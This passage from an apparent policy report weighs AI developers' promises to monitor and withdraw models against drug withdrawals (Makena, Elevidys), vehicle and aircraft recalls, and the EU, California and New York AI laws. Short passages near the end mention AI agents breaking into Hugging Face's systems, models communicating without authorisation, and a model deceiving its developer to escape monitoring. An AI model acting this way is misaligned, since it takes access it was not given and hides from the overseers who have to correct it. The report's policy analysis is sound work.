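At least nine of the 46 therefore received full approval without evidence that patients lived longer or better. In the larger group, 40% of conversions were based on longer survival and 44% on a longer time before the cancer grew or the patient died, a measure that is often another surrogate. One drug received full approval even though its confirmatory trial had a negative result.

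Judging the drugs by the 43% figure may understate their benefit. Slowing a cancer's growth can be worth something to a patient, and treatments that patients receive afterwards can hide a drug's effect on survival. Still, a company can formally fulfil its promise with a trial that doesn't measure what patients care about. An AI developer could do the same if it chose its own measure of harm.

The programme has also saved many years of life. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied about 179,000 Medicare patients who took cancer drugs during the early-access period, for 90 uses approved from 2012 to 2020. They estimated that early access gave these patients about 76,000 extra years of life, or five months each on average. Three uses, against melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain. Medicare spent an extra $20.1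 billion, about $263,000 for each year gained. The estimates come from a model that extends survival curves from trials, but changing its assumptions didn't alter the overall results much.

Seventeen per cent of the patients took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn, and in 2020 the share was 26%. Slow decisions made this worse. Among breast cancer drugs, uses that lengthened survival spent an average of 16 months in the programme, compared with 36 months for uses that did not. Companies have a commercial reason to seek full approval quickly only when their results are good, so early access tends to last longest for the products that least deserve it. Naci and colleagues estimate that each year of life would have cost Medicare about $179,000 if early access had lasted only 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial.

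### Makena's twelve years on the market

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In a trial of 463 women, 37% of those given the hormone delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. The drug was meant to produce healthier babies, but the trial was not designed to measure that. In 2006 the FDA's outside advisers voted 19 to 2 that there was no substantial evidence of such a benefit. After new data appeared on babies born only a few weeks early, the FDA approved Makena in February 2011 and required a confirmatory trial.

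That trial had begun in November 2009, but its last visit didn't take place until October 2018, according to *Makena Withdrawal* (Brennan, 2019). Early release had made the promised trial harder to carry out, because American women had little reason to join a study in which they might receive a placebo when a doctor could prescribe the drug. Most of the 1,708 participants came from Russia and Ukraine.

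The drug changed owners several times during this period. AMAG bought it in 2014 for $675 million and sold $252 million worth in 2015, $334 million in 2016 and $387 million in 2017. There is no evidence that AMAG deliberately slowed the trial, but it profited greatly from each year without a result.

In March 2019 AMAG announced that the trial had failed. Among babies whose mothers had received Makena, 5.4% died or had a serious complication, compared with 5.2% in the placebo group. Makena hadn't reduced early births either, but it stayed on sale for another four years.

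| Date | Event | Months since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal | 7 |
| October 2020 | The FDA proposes withdrawal and AMAG requests a hearing | 19 |
| August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing | 29 |
| October 2022 | After the hearing, advisers vote 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale during a new trial | 43 |
| January 2023 | The hearing officer sends her report to the FDA's leadership | 46 |
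| March 2023 | Covis, the new owner, offers to withdraw Makena over 21 weeks | 48 |
| April 2023 | The FDA rejects the delay and withdraws Makena immediately | 49 |

The FDA took 19 months to propose withdrawal and another ten to grant a hearing, so the company's appeal explains only part of the delay. Preparing for the hearing then took 14 months. Witten, who presided over it, spent part of that time on disputes about documents, the choice of experts and the wording of questions.

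Covis and the FDA agreed that the trial had failed to confirm a benefit to babies, but they disagreed about what to do next. Covis argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk than those in the original study, and it wanted to keep selling Makena to high-risk women while it ran another trial. It also pointed out that no other approved treatment existed. Many doctors were reluctant to lose the drug, and AMAG noted that five of the six practising obstetricians on the 2019 panel had voted to keep it. The FDA replied that a new placebo trial would probably take another decade and would be infeasible in the United States while Makena remained available.

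Fortune (2023) reported that the FDA had never before formally forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market, because companies had always agreed to withdraw them. Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey* reports that more than 310,000 women were treated with the drug. If use had been steady, about 100,000 of them would have received it after the failed trial, although doctors may have prescribed it less by then. The FDA did eventually carry out the withdrawal, so this promise would count as fully credible under a measure that ignored delay.

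### Elevidys and a refusal that lasted three days

Safety concerns can prompt a much faster response. Elevidys, from the American company Sarepta, is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Patients receive it once, so stopping sales can't help anyone who has already had it. In 2025 it had full approval for patients who could walk and conditional approval for those who could not, according to Stocktwits' *Sarepta Pauses Shipments Of DMD Drug Elevidys Amid FDA Label Review*.

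Two boys who could not walk died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. Sarepta announced the first death in March 2025 and the second in June, and it stopped supplying the drug to patients who could not walk. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that news emerged on July 17 that a third patient had died, a 51-year-old man in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy. The next day the FDA suspended Sarepta's trials for the man's disease, revoked a special status it had given the company's technology and asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys.

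Sarepta declined, explaining in its *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025) that the man had received a different product, at a different dose, made by a different process. It had also told the FDA about his death two weeks earlier. Its argument was serious because neither of the boys who died after taking Elevidys had belonged to the group Sarepta was still supplying.

On the evening of July 21, Sarepta reversed its decision and announced that it would pause shipments from the end of the following day. It said it wanted time to answer the FDA's questions and agree on a new safety label. It also hoped to preserve a productive working relationship with regulators, according to Myshko (2025) in *Sarepta to Pause Shipments of the Gene Therapy Elevidys*. Sarepta's shares had fallen by more than a third in a few days, according to The Pharma Letter's *Sarepta agrees to 'painful' pause of Elevidys shipments*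 (2025), though the third death probably caused much of that. Analysts cited in Value the Markets' *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure* thought continued defiance would have "irreparably damaged" the company's relationship with the agency.

The FDA had made only an informal request, but Sarepta stood to lose more by refusing than by pausing, because it needed the agency's cooperation on the label, the suspended trials and every future product. Anthropic, by contrast, withdrew Claude Fable 5 only under a government order.

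The pause for patients who could walk lasted about a week. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) reports that investigators had concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to Elevidys. Shipments for patients who could not walk stayed on hold, and in November 2025 the FDA removed its approval for them and added its most prominent type of warning to the label. *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) describes declining sales of Elevidys and growing competition a year after the dispute.

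### The 2022 reform

Congress strengthened the programme in December 2022. Until then, the FDA had wanted confirmatory trials to be under way by the time it approved a drug, but had little power to require this. Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, a senior official in its drug centre, told a conference that if a company met all the other criteria, "we couldn't say no", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* explains that withdrawing an approval was so laborious that the agency usually tried to persuade companies in private to withdraw drugs voluntarily.

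The FDA can now require a company to have its trial under way before approval, or to start it within a set time afterwards. It can also set enrolment targets, milestones and a completion date, FDA Law Blog reports. Companies must report their progress every six months. For withdrawals, Congress replaced the old hearing with a shorter process in which the company can meet officials and appeal in writing, and the public can comment. The FDA says its new withdrawal powers also cover drugs it approved before the reform, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Can Apply Faster Drug Withdrawal Powers Without New Guidance* (2023). The new powers didn't apply to Makena because its withdrawal had already begun.

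Requiring the trial to start early would not have solved Makena's problem, since its trial began 15 months before approval. Enrolment targets might have shown much sooner that American women weren't joining. The new procedure could also have shortened the two and a half years between the FDA's proposal and its decision.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a 2025 study of 166 uses of cancer drugs, found that companies finished confirmatory trials sooner when they had begun them before approval. But companies may start trials earlier when they are more confident in a drug, so the early start may not explain the whole difference.

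Pepaxto, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, was the first drug to go through the new withdrawal procedure. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in July 2023 and made its final decision in February 2024. That took about seven months, compared with 30 months for Makena. It was an easy test of the procedure, however, because the manufacturer had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States.

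Withdrawals have continued since. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that tracks the FDA's lists, reports that one use of the cancer drug Xpovio ended in April 2026 and two uses of Tazverik ended in June, after a safety problem appeared in Tazverik's confirmatory trial. The reform can't be the only reason for the increase, because by the time of the inspector general's review, before Congress acted, half of all withdrawals since 1992 had happened in January 2021 or later. It is also early to judge whether trials now finish faster. In the 2025 study, the median time from accelerated approval to conversion was 3.1 years, and the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years, so many drugs approved in 2023 are only now reaching a decision.

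### How far the comparison with AI goes

Drug makers promise something more definite than AI developers do. They must give the FDA a particular study, with agreed measures of success, by a particular date. Covis could therefore dispute what should happen to Makena, but not whether the trial had confirmed its benefit. A developer that promises only to monitor its model has no result to deliver, and can treat a lack of evidence as good news. It could promise more by naming a few harms before release and saying how and by when it will measure them, though its list would be far less complete than one for a drug.

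The FDA can also refuse to approve a drug, and its power over a company's next product gives the company a reason to comply even when the agency only makes a request, as Sarepta found. AI developers have mostly decided for themselves when to release a model. If a third of the unfinished drug trials were late even under a regulator with that much power, a voluntary promise to complete a study will probably be kept less reliably.

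The developer of a hosted model can run the study much more easily, however, because it can compare the model with an older version in an A/B test, without asking anyone to risk a placebo for a serious illness. It would mostly avoid Makena's enrolment problem. But a study of slow harms such as dependence would still take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

The two kinds of failure also differ in how much harm they do. A confirmatory trial usually tests whether a drug works, so a late withdrawal often means that patients took a drug that was useless, had side effects and cost money. A promise to monitor an AI model is mainly meant to catch harm, so delay can do much more damage. Elevidys is the closer comparison in that respect. The FDA and Sarepta stopped shipments within days of the third death becoming public, but that was four months after Sarepta announced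 the first.

A promise to withdraw an AI model would be worthless if withdrawal took as long as it does for drugs. The model in the earlier worked example became obsolete after 24 months, less than half the time that Makena stayed on sale after its failed trial. A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, but that speed would have saved little time in Makena's case, because nearly all of the four years went into reaching the decision to withdraw it. According to the FDA, the approval ended on the day it announced that decision, although some stock was already in circulation.

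## Recalls of aircraft, cars and medical software

A faulty aircraft or driverless car can kill people while its maker is still working on a repair, and the fault is often in software. Recalls of these products are therefore better evidence than most drug withdrawals of how well a promise to withdraw a harmful AI model would work.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing it down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had little chance of understanding what was happening.

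On November 7 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to remind pilots how to recover from such a dive. FlightGlobal noted that the order did not mention MCAS. By December 3 FAA engineers had calculated that, even with the reminder, there could be more than 15 further fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the fleet's 30-year life unless Boeing changed MCAS. They assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to react properly if MCAS misfired, and that the fleet would eventually grow to 4,800 aircraft. The forecast appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff that is highly critical of the FAA.

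The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and thought pilots could cope until then. The forecast of fifteen crashes in 30 years averages one every two years, but it was for a fleet that would grow to thousands, and fewer than 400 were flying that winter. If the risk is proportional to the number of aircraft, the forecast implied only about a 2% chance of another crash in the seven months before the fix. According to Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019), the FAA told Boeing that the risk was "sufficiently low" for the fleet to keep growing. Boeing said it had reached the same conclusion in its own analysis.

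Waiting was therefore defensible if the engineers' assumptions were right, but they had little evidence for the most important one, that pilots would react properly. FAA guidance expects pilots to recognise this kind of fault and react within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing later told the House committee that it could find no record of telling the FAA about this. If one crew in ten failed to react properly, the same arithmetic gives about a 20% chance of a crash before July. In 2023, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA still lacked good data on how pilots react to unusual situations, Homeland Security Today reports.

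It is also unclear who in the FAA's leadership knew about the forecast. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he was not familiar with the details of the forecast, and the FAA would not say which other senior officials had seen it. In February 2019 Bahrami and his colleagues described the crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

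On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS misfired again, killing 157 people. Within two days, China, Britain, Australia and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. The FAA said on March 12 that it had "no basis to order grounding". Some of its engineers in Seattle disagreed. An FAA official said one engineer's preliminary estimate suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat (2023). The FAA grounded the fleet on March 13, after Boeing showed that the two crashed flights had followed similar paths and that a part found at the crash site was in a position that allowed MCAS to activate.

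The forecast seems to have badly understated the risk, since the second crash came about three months after it was made, though a single crash could also have been bad luck. An FAA spokesman later argued that such forecasts tend to overstate the risk. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, told Congress that he would have grounded the aircraft after the first crash if he had known what he knew when he testified.

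The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to a news report carried by 2LT. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes, which put more passengers at risk and made a grounding more expensive. The FAA could have stopped deliveries in December 2018 without grounding the aircraft already in service, as a compromise between doing nothing and imposing the full cost of a grounding. Similarly, an AI developer can stop accepting new customers for a model while investigating it.

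The FAA acted much faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX over Portland, Oregon. It grounded 171 aircraft within hours and required an inspection of each before it could fly again. It also refused to let Boeing expand production of the MAX (FAA, 2024). The agency had probably learned from 2019, but the decision was also easier because the damage was obvious and inspectors could check the other aircraft for the same fault without waiting for new software.

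### What Cruise left out of its reports

In 2018, the FAA had the evidence it needed for a forecast, except for the simulator result. Regulators of driverless cars have sometimes lacked basic facts about a crash because the company did not supply them.

On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles an hour, causing severe injuries. A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes involving automated cars within a set time. Cruise reported the crash, but NHTSA found that two of its reports left out the dragging. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must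 Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* adds that the video Cruise originally gave California regulators ended when the taxi first stopped.

The missing part was the most important for judging Cruise's software, because the software had made the car move off with someone under it. A human driver had caused the first collision, and a careful human driving the taxi might not have avoided the second.

California suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers without a driver, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. On November 7 it filed a recall to update the software in all 950 of its cars, according to NHTSA and Fortune (2024). The cars were already off the road, so nobody had to rely on the new software while Cruise was still checking whether it worked.

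NHTSA penalized Cruise for the incomplete reports almost a year after the crash. Cruise had to pay $1.5 million, submit regular reports and meet the agency every quarter, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The fine was about $1,600 for each car in the fleet. A fine of that size won't deter a company from hiding the truth if it expects to lose its permit when the truth comes out. Because an incomplete report makes the harm less likely to be discovered, the penalty for concealment has to be large enough to cancel that advantage.

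NHTSA had opened an investigation of Cruise on October 16 after receiving two company reports of crashes involving pedestrians. It had also found two public reports of Cruise cars intruding on people in crosswalks. Bystanders can film a car on a public street but can't see a private conversation with an AI model, so a model's regulator would depend even more on what the developer chose to disclose.

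### Remote repairs by Tesla and Waymo

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA spent about two years examining roughly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot had been on, at least 13 of them fatal. It concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. It presented its concerns to Tesla in meetings that began on October 16, 2023, and Tesla filed a recall on December 12, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

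The recall covered about 2.03 million cars, but Tesla could send the new software over the internet, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. Tesla had updated 94% of the cars by July 2024, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the share at 98.8% by January 2026. Measured by the share of cars repaired, the recall was very successful.

NHTSA was less sure that the repair worked, and in April 2024 it opened a new inquiry because at least 20 cars with the update had crashed. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), NHTSA ran its own tests with the camera covered and found that the update made no difference to when the car began to warn the driver. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could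 easily reverse it.

Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that the update failed, since even a useful update could leave that many. To judge its effect, NHTSA would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update. The test with the covered camera is better evidence, but only about one way of defeating the system. Tesla's 98.8% figure shows only that the update arrived, and so would an AI developer's announcement that every user had received a safer version of its model.

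Waymo had even closer control of its cars because it operates them itself, as driverless taxis in several American cities. In autumn 2025, some drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo identified a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

In a letter dated November 5, Waymo reassured the Austin school district in Texas about its software updates. The district recorded five more violations after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. On November 17, Waymo told the district that it had fixed the problem. Waymo also said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its cars received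 their 20th citation of the school year on December 1.

Three days later the district again asked Waymo to stop running while children travel to and from school. A district spokesperson told Community Impact (2025) that Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused". On December 10 Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, but it applied to software released before November 5, which Waymo had already begun to replace. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. On January 23, 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, began its own investigation.

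Waymo told The Independent that its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers, and that their performance around buses had materially improved since the update. Both claims may be true. Only four more violations occurred between early December and mid-January, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a fair comparison would require knowing how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus. Still, pausing for a few hours on school days in one city would have cost Waymo much less than a full withdrawal. The company and the district had not agreed in advance how many violations would justify a pause, so each relied on its own view of the risk.

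The district could contradict Waymo's assurances because its buses carry their own cameras (Education Week, 2026). The equivalent for an AI model would be evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as hospital records of harm or a business customer's own logs.

### Medical devices that use AI

The FDA has authorised hundreds of medical devices that use AI, for example to find tumours on scans. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is similar to one already on the market and usually doesn't have to test it on patients first. Recalls of these devices give some evidence of what happens when developers release AI products with little testing.

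*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared all 950 AI-enabled medical devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Lee and colleagues estimate that a device has a 3.4% chance of a first recall in its first year. Their figures imply an average of about 1.2% a year over the next four years, so monitoring is most valuable soon after release.

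Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Recall odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from private ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead public companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that hospitals use these companies' devices more, so someone is more likely to notice a fault.

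In a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a less certain link between recalls and missing evidence. They examined 903 devices, which they divided by whether the company had reported a study of clinical performance. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices, after a median of 458 days.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
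|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% |

After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences among the devices, those with no information had a recall rate only about 1.4 times as high as those with a study, and the data were also compatible with no difference. But one of those differences was whether anyone had reported particular faults in the device. If poor testing leads to faults and faults lead to recalls, this adjustment would hide part of the effect of poor testing. Together, the two studies make it likely that less tested devices fail more often, but how much more often remains unclear.

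Recall counts are also an incomplete measure of harm. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so a company that repairs faults quietly will appear to have a better product. The Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. Ren and colleagues searched safety notices from 18 European countries and an American database of adverse events, and found nothing in either about 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Their search may have missed reports filed under other names, but a regulator that relied on such sources alone would probably have had no warning of many of these faults.

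Recalls can also take a long time to finish. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were unresolved when their study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

### When recalls worked

Boeing, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo all had to report certain failures to a regulator, and each could identify the aircraft or cars affected. This made recalls possible, but it didn't prevent the second 737 MAX crash or Waymo's later school bus violations. The recalls that protected people best kept the product out of use until its maker had repaired it. These are a few famous cases, and successful recalls attract less attention, but there is good reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere.

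While the 737 MAX was grounded, Boeing lost about $1 billion a month, so it had a strong incentive to satisfy the FAA. Tesla and Waymo lost much less while their products stayed in use, and their regulator had to gather evidence that the repairs were inadequate. Taking a product out of use shifts the burden of proof to the company, which usually knows most about the fault.

Withdrawing a product also allows time to test the fix properly. The FAA often delegates checks to Boeing, but it checked the changes to the 737 MAX itself. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) describes repeated tests of how the new software behaved when parts of the system failed. In January 2020 the flight computers on a test aircraft did not start properly with the revised software, although it had caused no such problem in simulators. If Boeing had sent that version straight to aircraft in service, airlines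 would have discovered the fault themselves.

The power to stop a product also has to belong to someone who sees the evidence. The Austin school district had video of Waymo's violations but could only ask the company to stop. FAA engineers had forecast more crashes, but the agency's head of safety did not know the details. California's regulators could suspend Cruise's permit, but Cruise had not shown them everything. Whether any authority has comparable powers over general AI models is a separate legal question, although the US government's order of June 2026 showed that an authority can force a developer to act within hours.

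Hosted AI models are as easy to trace as aircraft, cars or medical software, unlike copies of open-weight models. The developer of a hosted model can also keep customers on an older model while outsiders test the repaired one, whereas an airline with no spare aircraft has no substitute while its grounded planes are repaired.

For a common fault, a developer and a regulator could agree in advance how long a repaired model must run without the fault recurring. Waymo's cars had received 20 citations in roughly 15 weeks of school. If the update had only halved that rate, the chance of no violations in the next four and a half weeks of school would have been about 5%, so a clean record of at least that length would have been reasonable evidence that the rate had fallen by more than half. Such a trial doesn't work for a rare catastrophe, because a clean record is weak evidence that the risk has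 fallen.

Testers have to provoke a rare fault deliberately. Outside testers could collect many examples of a model's failure, give the developer half of them and keep the rest secret. If the repaired model handled the first half well but still failed on the second, the developer would have fixed only the cases it had seen. The success of Anthropic's new Fable 5 filter against the bypass Amazon reported, for example, doesn't show how well the filter would block a different one.

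## Laws and official powers that enforce the promise

Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX until Boeing had repaired it, but few authorities have similar power over AI models. The European Commission can have a general-purpose model withdrawn. California and New York can fine a developer for concealing a serious incident or breaking its own published safety rules, but their AI safety laws don't let officials take a model off the market. The US government forced the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries.

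The table gives the rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rules | Monitoring after release | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who can order withdrawal | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (mostly from December 2027) | Required, under a written plan | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
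| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Required as part of managing risk | "Without undue delay" | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework provides | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Nobody, under this law | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Whatever the developer's own framework provides | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Nobody, under this law | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
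| US export controls | None specific to AI models | None specific to AI models | Commerce Department, for foreign users | Fines and up to 20 years in prison |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has different rules for a finished product and for the model inside it. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and runs on an OpenAI model. The software is a *high-risk system*, a category that also includes credit scoring and many medical devices. The company must follow the rules for such systems, while OpenAI has separate duties as the provider of a *general-purpose model*.

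Article 72 comes close to making a monitoring promise compulsory. The seller must write a monitoring plan, then collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Under Article 73, the seller must report a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, as soon as it finds a link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. Article 20 requires a seller with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's requirements to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it immediately, without waiting for an order.

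These duties have little practical effect yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the hiring software. For AI built into other products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the law firm VdA. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but they apply only to systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so they seem to cover almost nothing until those rules take effect.

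The rules for general-purpose models did not move. The strictest apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to the European Commission, developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. Developers that sign it agree to monitor models after release and to report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risk becomes unacceptable, but they set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

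Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission itself has also been able to request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to the official text in its *Article 93*. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine under Article 101. For AI systems, the Act uses "withdrawal" to mean stopping further supply, while a "recall" can include disabling a system that customers already have. Cutting off existing users of a hosted model would therefore be closer to a recall.

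Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes withdrawal as the most extreme response to a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk. The Commission must evaluate a model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk. Article 93 sets no such test for withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", so developers know the Commission can order a withdrawal but not what would lead it to do so.

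Under the same article, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can hold talks with the developer before requesting anything. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, according to Lawfare. For example, a developer could commit to withdrawing its model within 24 hours of a specified finding. Once that commitment was binding, the developer could no longer drop it by revising its safety policy. However, these talks are for risks that already worry the Commission, and developers don't have to offer such a commitment before every release.

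Draft procedural rules would let the Commission gather the evidence it needs by inspecting a model's source code and weights, and the computers it runs on, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role. But the Commission's authority covers only the European market, so a developer could comply with a withdrawal request and keep selling the same model elsewhere.

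### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), after lawmakers rewrote much of it to match California's law. Both laws place their main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

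Each of these developers must publish a safety framework. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) also obliges them to "implement" and "comply with" their frameworks, and California can penalise a developer for breaking its own. A monitoring promise in a framework is therefore a legal duty.

But neither state requires the framework to include a promise to withdraw a model. The framework must describe how the developer will identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the response could be an internal review. A cautious company lawyer will prefer a commitment to take "appropriate measures" over one to suspend a model within two hours, because the attorney general can enforce the two-hour deadline, while the vaguer wording carries very little risk. This is a serious flaw in laws that otherwise make promises more credible, and requiring a list of triggers for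 withdrawal would fix it.

Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. In New York they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. That rule would allow a revision like the one in which Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It doesn't require developers to keep a released model under the framework that was in force when customers started using it.

### Which incidents count

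The two states define a critical safety incident in similar, narrow terms. New York's version, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, covers cases where someone is hurt because an outsider stole or tampered with a model's weights, or because the developer lost control of the model. Beyond those cases, it covers only harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring and thereby makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

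When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). An earlier version of the bill might have covered more incidents. A California State Assembly analysis lists changes that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. As a result, officials may first hear of a dangerous fault after it has injured someone, even if the developer saw it in a harmless form months before.

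The delusions and emotional dependence that some ChatGPT users developed would probably not count either, because nobody lost control of the model and the harms came from many separate conversations. Europe's definition of a serious incident fits these cases better because it includes serious harm to one person's health. A developer could still dispute whether its model caused the harm.

A reporting deadline doesn't shorten the detection lag, because it starts only after the developer learns something about the incident. In California, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred, or from when it has learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has, if that is earlier. At OpenAI, a team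 noticed unauthorised communication by the models in May, but nobody reported how significant it was. If the incident had otherwise qualified, New York could have argued that the 72 hours began in May.

Both states keep the reports out of public records. This probably makes developers more candid and protects details that could help attackers, but customers can't respond to incidents they don't know about. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first report on these incidents by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due a year later. In *Trust but Verify*, an assessment of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules, and say California still has to make sure it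 receives enough information about serious incidents.

Employees can supply some of what the official reports leave out. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing a covered employee for telling the authorities about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess or manage these risks, which excludes many people. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not be protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has no section on whistleblowers, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower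 law.

### Smaller fines and a possible kill switch

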